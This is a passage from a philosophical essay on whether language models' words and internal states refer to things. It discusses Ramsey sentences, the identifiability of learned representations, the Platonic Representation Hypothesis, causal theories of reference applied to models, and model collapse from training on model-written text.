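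A list of the sentences a model affirms leaves out how confident the model is in each. This matters because a Ramsey sentence combines the whole theory into a single claim. If 100 sentences each independently have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

### Probabilities of strings

The model's probabilities keep the degrees that a list leaves out. They also account for the prompt, since p(y | x) already includes the context x. Strictly, though, p(y | x) is the probability that the token y comes next, so the theory is about text. To get a theory about wells and fevers, we have to treat some of these probabilities as degrees of confidence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after "Does boiling kill morbs?", we might take it to be 90% confident that boiling kills morbs. But that probability also depends on how often writers answer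 "yes" rather than "of course", and on how readily they agree with whoever is asking.

Even if we had clean degrees of confidence, a Ramsey sentence might not preserve the reasoning they support. Raatikainen's *Ramsification and Inductive Inference* reviews an argument, separate from Newman's, that replacing T-terms with variables may destroy the inductive links between a theory and observation. *The Probability of a Ramsey Sentence* (2013) traces the debate to Carl Hempel and Israel Scheffler.

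The village doctor can illustrate the problem with a smaller theory, that everyone with morbs gets a fever and a rash. When a patient comes in with a fever, the doctor takes this as some evidence of morbs, and so expects a rash. The theory's Ramsey sentence is that there is some condition X such that everyone with X gets a fever and a rash. This is true whatever happens in the village, because X can be the condition of having both symptoms. If nobody has both, X applies to nobody and the sentence is still true. Its probability is therefore 1, and it gives the doctor no reason to expect a rash.

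The doctor can repair this case by adding that most people with a fever have morbs. The Ramsey sentence then implies that most people with a fever get a rash. But the added sentence describes the frequency of morbs among feverish villagers, whereas a model's probability is at best its confidence in a particular sentence. Someone would have to work out the frequencies from the confidences before writing the theory down.

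### Internal states

An inferred concept has no obvious place among sentences or strings, because by definition the corpus has no word for it. If a model tracks something that nobody has named, we have to look for it in the model's internal states. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes training as converting relations among words into relations among numbers. On this approach, those numerical relations would take the place of axioms.

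A model's states don't assert anything by themselves. If two lists of numbers are close together, that is a fact about the model, and it becomes a claim about fevers only if we have a rule for turning closeness into a statement. Before looking for such a rule, we need to know which facts about the states reflect what the model has learned and which are accidents of a particular training run.

### How far predictions fix the states

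The last step of a typical language model has a simple form:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes from the context x, and g(y) is a vector of the same length that it stores for the token y. The token's score is the dot product f(x) · g(y), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sign ∝ means that we still have to divide by the total over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other models have this form, however many layers they use to compute f.

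Now take any invertible matrix A, which is a grid of numbers that turns each vector into another in a way that we can undo. Multiply every f(x) by A and every g(y) by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The scores don't change:

(Af) · (A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = fᵀg = f · g

For example, let f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3). Their product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Let A = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first entry and halves the second. Its inverse transpose halves the first entry and doubles the second. Applying A to f gives (4, ½), and applying the inverse transpose to g gives (½, 6). The product of these new vectors is 4 × ½ + ½ × 6 = 5.

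The predictions are the same, but the vectors are arranged differently. Suppose the vector for the context "She drank from the well, and by Thursday she had a" is (2, 1), and the model has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | g before | g after | Score, before and after | Distance from "fever" before | Distance from "fever" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 3) | (½, 6) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
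| cough | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| violin | (−3, 3) | (−1½, 6) | −3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Both versions give "fever" a probability of about 73%, "cough" about 27% and "violin" about 0.02%. But the nearest neighbour of "fever" is "cough" in one version and "violin" in the other, so predictions alone do not determine which vectors are close together.

There is one more harmless change, which is to add the same vector c to every g(y). This adds f · c to every token's score, and the division by the total cancels it out. For this reason the theorem below is about differences, g(y) − g(y₀), where y₀ is any token that we choose as a reference point. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, adapt it from Roeder and colleagues. It requires three conditions:

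1. The two models have the same tokens, and their vectors have the same length, d.
2. They give exactly the same probability to every token in every context.
3. In at least one of them, the context vectors span the whole d-dimensional space, and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀). This is the diversity condition.

Then there is an invertible matrix that turns one model's context vectors into the other's, and its inverse transpose does the same for the differences between token vectors. The only other freedom is the shift by c.

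The proof is short. If two models make the same predictions, the ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens is the same in both. The division by the total cancels out of this ratio, so taking logarithms gives

f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f′(x) · (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))

We choose d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are independent and make those vectors the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). Neither L nor L′ depends on the context, so the same matrix relates f(x) to f′(x) for every x.

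The diversity condition needs at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has far more than that, with about 50,000 tokens and a d of 768 in its smallest version. If the condition fails, models that make the same predictions can differ in more ways. For example, suppose the vectors have three entries but all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane. Then the part of f(x) at right angles to that plane never affects a prediction, and two models that agree on every prediction can differ arbitrarily in that part. Marconato and colleagues proved a more general theorem for such cases, which relates only the parts of the vectors that contribute to predictions. The theorem also covers models whose vectors have different numbers of entries.

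Some patterns, such as parallelism, hold for any choice of A. Researchers have often found that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, two such steps are parallel exactly when the log odds between the words in one pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds between the words in the other, in every context. The model's predictions therefore determine whether the pattern holds, and every diverse model of the same size with the same predictions has it. But the proof doesn't require the strings to mean anything, so four strings of random letters and digits could form the same pattern.

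The claim "There are functions f and g such that p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))" has the form of a Ramsey sentence, with f and g as the variables and the strings and their probabilities as the fixed vocabulary. By the theorem, it has a family of realizers, one for each A, so under Lewis's rule no particular vector is the referent of "f(x)". But the members of the family share definite features, such as parallelism, and a theory could refer to those.

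### Models that make nearly the same predictions

In practice, separately trained models almost never meet the second condition of making exactly the same predictions, even when they are trained on the same data. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal predictions are enough to make two models' states close to linearly related. They measured the gap between the models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions match. Next-token training in effect reduces this divergence between a model and the source of its text. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the gap between two models can be as small as we like while their states remain far from any linear relation.

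Their construction starts with a model whose token vectors all have length ρ and whose context vectors each point closest to the vector of the most probable next token. They build a second model by shuffling the token vectors and moving the context vectors along with them. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same token, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero. But the shuffle changes which tokens are neighbours, and therefore which token is second most probable. When they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the models' states, after the best linear adjustment of each, never rose above 0.001, where 1 means that a matrix relates them perfectly.

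The same thing can happen without a contrived example. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same pictures. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two runs performed almost equally well, but the correlation was only 0.55. These classifiers used vectors with just two entries, which leaves very little room to arrange the clusters, and wider networks ended up more alike in an experiment on artificial data. Roeder and colleagues also found encouraging signs in language models. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the final layers, which the theorem covers, were much more strongly correlated than three earlier ones.

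A stricter comparison of predictions does provide a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' scores for every token, so a disagreement about two very improbable tokens counts as much as one about two likely ones. If the scores are close enough, a matrix must approximately map one model's states to the other's. KL divergence also limits the squared difference in scores if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but that limit is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

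Much of what determines a model's states therefore lies in predictions that hardly affect its performance, such as whether "violin" or "trombone" is the less likely word for what someone will have by Thursday after drinking from a well. This matters for distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). In experiments on images, students trained to minimize the KL divergence between their predictions and the teacher's lost concepts that a linear test could detect in the teacher's states. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept more of these concepts. If inferred concepts behave in the same way, two models could give nearly the same answers without sharing those concepts.

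All these guarantees concern the last layer, but researchers often look for concepts in earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends a weaker guarantee to any layer. A layer's states are nearly fixed up to a rigid movement, such as a rotation, as long as later layers do not stretch or squash small differences too much.

### What agreement between models measures

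None of this determines what a state refers to. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that Roeder and colleagues relate one learned representation to another, whereas identifiability usually means relating a learned representation to the real variables that generated the data. Putnam's thought experiment, in which people on two planets use "water" for different liquids, illustrates the difference. If people on both planets wrote exactly the same texts, models trained on those texts could have the same states, and comparing the states would not show which model's "water" came from people who drink H2O.

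In 2024 Huh and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from agreement between models. They proposed that the states of increasingly capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that agreement grows with capability, even between models of text and models of images. To measure agreement, they gave two models matching inputs, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each model, they computed how similar its states were for every two inputs, then compared the two sets of similarities.

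*Reality and Practice* accepts the finding but calls the mathematics "purely relational" because the method compares similarities with similarities. According to the original analysis, the models converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the data. The paper concludes that the mathematics doesn't require a Platonic reality and, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, suggests that models are converging on a system of human use. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* makes the same point about single vectors. If we run the same training algorithm twice, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, so the information in it is "relational, not absolute".

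*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a state usually occurs when there is a dog, but a horse in bad light also sets it off, we need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. Two models might both have such a state and respond to the same dogs and horses, but their perfect agreement would not tell us which description is correct.

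Newman's objection does not make these comparisons empty. They use a definite relation, similarity between states, and researchers know in advance which caption goes with which photograph, so the states could have failed to agree. Sometimes the agreement is even strong enough to recover the pairing, although this still only matches one model's states with another's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that Schnaus and colleagues matched the states of image models to those of language models without any paired examples, and used the result to sort pictures into ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

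Researchers also dispute the extent of the agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual scores rise with the size of a network even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared. Text and image models still agreed about which items are near neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions, whether the structure is local or global and whether it consists of relations or distances, and tests them separately. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that four studies with different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and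 What Does It Mean?* that agreement still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and images remains well below agreement between two models of the same kind.

As the example of "fever" and "violin" showed, even identical predictions would not guarantee the same neighbours. Where models do share neighbours, something else must contribute, such as similar training methods or similar data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* treats it as a serious possibility that the common structure reflects the human conditions that produced all the data, since people both took the photographs and wrote the captions. That would weaken the case for a Platonic reality, but it would fit the proposal about text, which requires the relations in a model to come from how people use words.

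## How reference passes from human writers to a model

Even perfect agreement between two models would not determine what their words refer to, so something outside the models must. According to the proposal's third premise, the people who wrote the corpus do this, because their words already referred to things and a model's words inherit that reference. Most defences of this premise apply an account of reference much older than language models.

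### Luke and Peano

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers to give up the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the problem with that view using a student called Luke. He first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke then repeats the claim in a text to a friend.

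Luke's message is false because of a fact about Peano. If the description fixed the reference, "Peano" in the message would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. So Luke can refer to Peano even though he couldn't tell him from Gödel and his only substantial belief about him is wrong.

In Kripke's alternative, somebody first fixes the reference of a name, either by giving it to a thing that is present, as parents name a baby, or by stipulating that it names whatever fits some description. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, and speakers later in the chain still refer to the original thing. Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong, because "beech" refers to beeches even when they use it.

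Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the argument that a model can't refer because it receives only strings. Suppose ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells out Luke's sentence. The trail isn't about Peano, because nothing connects it to him. Now suppose developers train a model on the article Luke read, and the model produces the same sentence. Neither Luke nor the model has met Peano, but the strings in the model's corpus, unlike the ants' trail, have a history of use that leads back to him, whether or not the model has access to that history.

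Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano therefore depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community that uses the name for him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle this, but they think chatbots' ordinary use of language counts in favour, and they answer two reasons for doubt. The first is that members of the community must be able to draw suitable inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", and a model may not be able to. They reply that these inferences are connections between words, which models are good at learning. The second is that a speaker must intend to refer, and a model may have no such intention. They reply that an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs can't be what fixes reference, because Luke intends to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete and still refers to Peano. A weaker requirement is an implicit intention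 to use words as one's community does, which even a small child has. They leave open whether a model can have this intention.

They also note that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its corpus comes from all of them, and that this could make the reference of its words indeterminate. The same is true of people on a smaller scale. When a model produces "football" with no hint of whether the topic is British or American, there may be no fact about which game the word refers to. This is only a minor problem for the proposal as long as context settles what the word refers to in most cases.

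### From a photocopier to a large model

A model may not need to belong to a community for its words to refer. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism, the view that a model's words can refer even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions and merely transmits what people wrote, as a printing press does. They are unsure the view is correct, mainly because it does not easily explain how names coined by a model could refer, but their defence gives the most detailed account so far of how reference could pass through a machine.

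One account distinguishes basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name has basic meaning because an agent produced it. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, but its meaning is derivative. It refers because it is causally connected to the word the biographer wrote, whether or not anyone intended to make the copy.

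Instead of a photocopier, we can imagine a program that picks single words at random from a corpus and prints them. Each word is a copy of one that somebody wrote, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. But nearly everything the program prints is gibberish. Even if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would mean nothing, according to Lederman and Mahowald, because the order of the words would be an accident and nothing would supply the "glue" that binds them into a sentence.

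A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous one does a little better. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But it chose "plays" without taking "Shakespeare" into account. Some of its short phrases may be meaningful, but its longer sentences probably aren't. A program that looks at the previous thousand words almost always finds only one way to continue, so it copies whole passages like a photocopier.

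Unlike these three programs, a fourth can produce a new sentence that means something. It replaces the names in a sentence from the corpus with other names, so the sentence about Shakespeare might become "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it is meaningful. Its words and structure come from the corpus, and the program reliably preserves the structure.

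A large model has to preserve more than grammatical structure, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald cite the example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". The feature they propose is intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand an occurrence of it in line with the conventions of English. A model's sentences have derivative meaning if the model is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its corpus, so that it passes this feature on. They offer a rough test with two parts:

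1. If developers trained the model on intelligible text, would it reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If they trained it on gibberish, would it produce gibberish?

Large models pass both parts. They also produce falsehoods, but "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is perfectly intelligible, so falsehoods don't count against them.

The claim that a large model copies words is the least convincing part of this account. The random program copies one particular occurrence of "Shakespeare", written by one author. When a large model produces "Shakespeare", the result depends on parameters that training adjusted a little at every occurrence of the name, so there is no single original. This hardly matters for "Shakespeare", since nearly all of those occurrences refer to the poet, but it does matter for "football", which writers use for different sports. For such words, the model must be sensitive both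 to which use fits the context and to whether the result is intelligible. Lederman and Mahowald avoid some of these complications by assuming, for simplicity, that only names refer.

### Whether the chain needs intentions

Kripke wrote that each person in the chain who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear about Napoleon and name my pet aardvark "Napoleon", I am not using the name to refer to the emperor. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, concludes that Kripke's account seems to exclude language models unless they can have such intentions.

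Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to show that they don't need them. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all, and reasons as follows:

1. Once someone has learned a name, they use it more or less automatically. They keep referring to its bearer as long as they don't form an intention to use the name differently.
2. When they first pick up the name, something must ensure that their use of it will continue the earlier use. In people, an intention does this.
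3. Kripke included the intention in order to secure this continuity and exclude cases like the aardvark, so anything else that secures it will do.
4. Next-token training secures it in a model, because it produces a system that applies words as the texts in its corpus do.
5. The names in a model's output therefore refer to what they refer to in the corpus.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green disputes the fourth step, Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Green argues that models don't learn words the way people do, since nobody has shown that children learn them by placing them in a vector space. Models don't use words the same way either, because a text may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or issuing a warning, while a text-only model can't see a ball and, on Koch's own assumptions, can't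 warn anyone.

This shows that Koch's wording of the step is too strong, but he doesn't need the strong version. A photocopier doesn't use words as a biographer does, and Luke doesn't use "Peano" as a historian of mathematics would. The argument only needs training to preserve what a word refers to, and Green allows that a weaker version might be enough. A more serious limitation, which Koch himself points out, is that continuity depends on how developers train models. They could train one to deviate from human use. Training that rewards high scores doesn't directly penalise a model for using a word oddly as long as its answers are good. The continuity comes from next-token training, and later stages could weaken it.

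Green reaches a similar conclusion using J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. A speaker performs a phatic act by producing words while being sensitive to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Their sentence means that the dog barks, and it may be true. If dust settles on the floor in the shape of the same letters, no phatic act has occurred, and the shapes aren't even words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so on this view they produce real words, which carry their usual meaning.

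This approach has the advantage of covering every word a model can use. Kripke's chain begins when somebody names something, which makes sense for "Peano" but not for "every", "not" or "might". The proposal about text depends heavily on such words, along with "causes" and "is part of", so it can't rest on an account of names alone. Someone who thinks that only agents perform acts won't want to say that a model performs phatic acts, but they can still accept the comparison with a photocopier, which copies "not" as well as it copies "Shakespeare".

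### What a word's history leaves open

Ostertag has a further objection, which would apply even if intentions were unnecessary. To explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to find a difference between them. If John develops paresis and his two friends don't, it helps to know that only John had untreated syphilis, since nobody gets paresis without it. Similarly, the history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's other planet, because that history contains H2O and no XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone ever talked about also contained oxygen.

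Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously settle what "water" refers to. Whenever chemists are around H2O, they are also around oxygen. They also call drinking water "water", so they don't reserve the word for pure H2O. Their scientific use varies too. A chemist will accept any ordinary mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath, but not when measuring how isotopes affect a reaction. Ostertag concludes that a word's natural history alone does not fix what it refers to.

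This seems correct, but the difficulty is about how "water" came to refer to H2O in the first place, and it is the same for people as for models. Something settles the reference for people, such as their intention to name a liquid rather than one of its ingredients, and their habit of correcting each other accordingly. Whatever settles it was in place before any training began, so a model only has to inherit the result. This reply has to count people's intentions and habits as part of the anchor, because a causal connection between the word and the stuff in the river isn't enough on its own.

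Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the whole approach. They are internalists, who think that the meaning of a word is something in the mind of a speaker, such as instructions for assembling a concept. In their view, words don't refer to anything. People refer, by using words, and models lack the mental structures that make this possible. They raise several more specific problems:

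- The causal account suits names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", but the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts and not to an object. Words like "here" and "us" depend on a speaker who is somewhere and has someone in mind.
- Models process tokens, which often aren't words and have no history of use. The tokenizer of GPT-4, for instance, divides "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".
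- The notion of a speech community is too vague to explain what words refer to.

The objection that models process tokens rather than words is the easiest to answer. A photocopier works with patches of ink, but its copies still contain words because it preserves the patterns that form them. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about a program that chooses one letter at a time. If it reliably produced real words because the letters in its corpus formed words, those words would have derivative meaning. Vagueness is no worse a problem for models than for people, as long as we can tell which community's use a given text continues.

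The point about "here" and "us" is right, so such words should not count as anchored. "Democracy" is a harder case. If the word's history goes back to a concept in people's heads, a model may be able to inherit that connection too, but the causal account doesn't explain how that concept applies to some governments and not to others. The proposal has to take this for granted, as it did for "mortgage".

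Internalism would rule out inherited reference, but it may allow a substitute. Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a model's summary of research on electrons true or false, and they worry that if its words mean nothing, the burden of truth falls entirely on readers. They suggest that the summary is about electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. If "about" is strong enough to make the summary false when it gets electrons wrong, its anchored words still constrain what the world must be like for the summary to be true, which is what the anchoring proposal requires.

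### The designers' intentions

If meaning requires intentions, they might be those of the people who built the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues for this view, against Koch. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers are enough. Similarly, a thermostat displays a truth about the temperature because somebody designed it to.

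According to the essay, the names a model uses refer because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and succeeded. They can't refer through a chain of communication, because training uses the texts as data about sequences of words, not as sentences about anyone, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence because the model was repeating public descriptions of such systems.

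The comparison with counting is better evidence, but it is weaker than it seems. Nobody could recover the books from a count of the word "and", whereas training produces a system that outputs "Peano" where people would use "Peano". A photocopier doesn't treat a page as sentences either, yet its copies still have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a problem for any appeal to designers' intentions. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built exactly the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. Designers' intentions may add something, but the essay accepts that an accidental duplicate of a model, which nobody had trained on human text, would not produce truths, so the human writers are necessary even on this view.

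### Whether reference reaches the internal states

A photocopier can produce a word that refers to Shakespeare without having any internal state that represents him, and the same might be true of a language model. In that case, the words in the model's output would still refer to things, but concepts it had inferred would not, because there is no word for it to copy. Those concepts can refer to something only if the model's internal states are also about the world.

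Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how lists of numbers could be about anything. They distinguish five things people call grounding: a representation's connection to a thing in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what the partners in a conversation both understand, or to a database. They argue that only the connection to the world solves the problem, because the others connect representations to more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but considers the problem unsolved.

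Even complete sensory data wouldn't automatically make a model's words refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine fitting millions of babies with a brain implant that records everything they perceive and do, then training a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would connect "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But like a language model, it would learn only from data that people generated through their dealings with the world. It would differ from a language model in degree, because it would have far more information about what the world is like.

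What a state needs, on their account, is to meet two conditions:

1. It stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to the thing it represents. Roughly, the state tends to occur when the thing is there, because of a causal connection between them.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or learning, has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because carrying that information isn't its function. Certain neurons in the visual system do represent edges, because they respond to edges and evolution selected them for doing so. Having a function also makes error possible. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function. This is one answer to Fodor's question about the state that responds to dogs, and to horses in bad light. If the state was selected for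 responding to dogs, its response to a horse is a mistake.

A text-only model can plausibly meet the first condition indirectly. Suppose an internal state tends to occur when the text describes someone with a fever. People tend to write such texts because someone had a fever, so the state carries some information about fevers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite Liétard and colleagues, who found that the states of several language models carry information about where cities are, and that larger models carry more.

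The second condition is more difficult. Next-token training keeps the fever state because it helps to predict words, so one could say that its function is to carry information about text. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasised training on human feedback, which can favour answers that fit the world over answers that merely resemble the corpus. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training produce text that seems just as meaningful. This objection is fair for words, which can inherit their meaning when they are copied, but it is less clear that the two kinds of model are alike in their internal states. A defender of next-token training could say that the state helps to predict words only because writers were responding to real fevers, so the information about fevers is part of why training kept it. Theories of representation differ on whether this means the state represents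 fevers or the word "fever".

Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference through a chain, but thinks this leaves out how the inheritance guides what a model does. He also objects to the idea that a single word or state "hooks onto" a single thing. In his account, reference depends on a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and ways of correcting mistakes through which a word or a whole discourse concerns a particular thing. A model needs such a profile to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. People's profiles also include perceptions, memories and feelings, but a model has only the traces those profiles have left in text. Training turns these traces into weights and patterns of activation. Each profile is spread over many numbers and may overlap with others, so the model needs context to pick out the right one.

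Rhee calls the result derivative reference and says the evidence for it, such as internal features that respond to particular entities, is indirect. His account fits the proposal well because it places reference in a network of relations rather than in isolated states. But a profile can't replace the chain. Everything in Luke's profile of Peano, apart from the name, fits Gödel better. For an inferred concept, which has no name and no chain of its own, the profile alone would have to determine what the concept refers to.

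### Meaning for readers and meaning for the model

Some critics accept that a model's output means something to us but deny that it means anything to the model. Stevan Harnad used the example of a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary to address this distinction. He wanted the meaning of a system's symbols to be intrinsic to the system, not dependent on people's interpretation. Harnad allows that people learn many words from other words, but only because they have first connected enough words to their own experience, which a text-only model has not done.

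Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in place of the other. The octopus has never seen a coconut and doesn't know that the signals are about anything. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that nobody could learn this relation from form alone.

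Mandelkern and Linzen reply that whether a model's words refer is a separate question from whether the model can learn what they refer to. In their last example, Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with other people only through text on a screen. If he learns to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most of us would say that he has referred to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it doesn't show that models refer, because Izzy is a person and presumably means something by what he writes.

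The complaint also confuses dependence on a writer with dependence on a reader. If someone accidentally photocopies a page of a Shakespeare biography and nobody ever reads the copy, the name on it still refers to Shakespeare, because its meaning depends on the biographer and not on a reader. The reference a model inherits from human writers is derivative in the same way, so it isn't intrinsic in Harnad's sense, but readers don't project it onto the output either.

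The remaining complaint is that none of this gives a model any understanding of its words. The third premise doesn't claim that it does, but the proposal as a whole refers to a model's knowledge, and a library contains true sentences about fevers without knowing anything. Anyone who thinks a theory's holder must understand its O-terms will say that the corpus anchors a theory that belongs to the writers and readers, and that the model only stores it. The two conditions for internal states are an attempt to give the model a larger share in holding the theory, so the complaint is only as strong as the case that they aren't met.

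### "Just more theory"

Putnam later turned against the idea that causes could fix reference once and for all. His argument resembles Newman's, but it applies to ordinary sentences with all their words in place. A simple version goes like this:

1. Pair off Peano with Gödel, and pair everything else with itself.
2. Let each name refer to the partner of its usual referent. "Gödel" now refers to Peano.
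3. Let each predicate apply to a thing exactly when it usually applies to that thing's partner. "Proved that arithmetic is incomplete" now applies to Peano.
4. Every sentence is then true or false just as before. "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is still true, but it is now about Peano.

The same method works for relations, and for any other way of pairing things off. So even a complete list of true sentences doesn't determine what its words refer to. The sentences in a corpus therefore can't by themselves anchor a model's words.

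A causal theorist answers that "Peano" refers to the man at the beginning of the chain, and that this excludes the new interpretation. Putnam replied that this answer is "just more theory". It adds another sentence to the list, and we can reinterpret its words, such as "refers" and "causes", along with the rest.

David Lewis and Michael Devitt both answered that this is a misunderstanding of the causal theory. According to the theory, causation itself fixes reference, rather than our acceptance of a sentence about causation. People referred to things for thousands of years before anyone proposed a causal theory.

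A language model's training corpus contains many sentences about causal theories of reference, and the model can repeat them. Putnam's method applies to all of these sentences, but not to the events that led from Peano, through the people who knew him and those who wrote about him, to the servers where the model was trained, because those events aren't sentences that can be reinterpreted.

Putnam was not satisfied with this answer, because it assumes that the world itself singles out causation as the relation that matters for reference, rather than some relation that results from swapping things around. His doubt applies to human words too, so it gives no reason to think that models are worse off. But on the causal answer, the chain that anchors words lies outside the text, so a model can't establish by examining the text that its words are anchored.

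### When a model wrote the training text

Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models produced. Some of this text enters the training data unintentionally, through the web. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that about half of newly published English-language articles were written mainly by AI, though it relied on detection software, which makes mistakes. Developers also add model-written text deliberately. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mixture for its model Phi-4, not counting web pages that a model had rewritten.

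If a model can inherit reference from its training text, a second model trained on the first model's output can inherit it too. A photocopy of a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. Similarly, his name in the second model's output traces back through the first model's output and corpus to people who wrote about him. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, there can be any number of steps, provided that each one preserves intelligibility. On Koch's account, each round of training must also preserve the use of the word.

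Repeated copying does more damage to what the text says. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that rare content disappeared and errors accumulated when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on the first one's output, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models didn't collapse this way if each generation's text was added to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens on the web.

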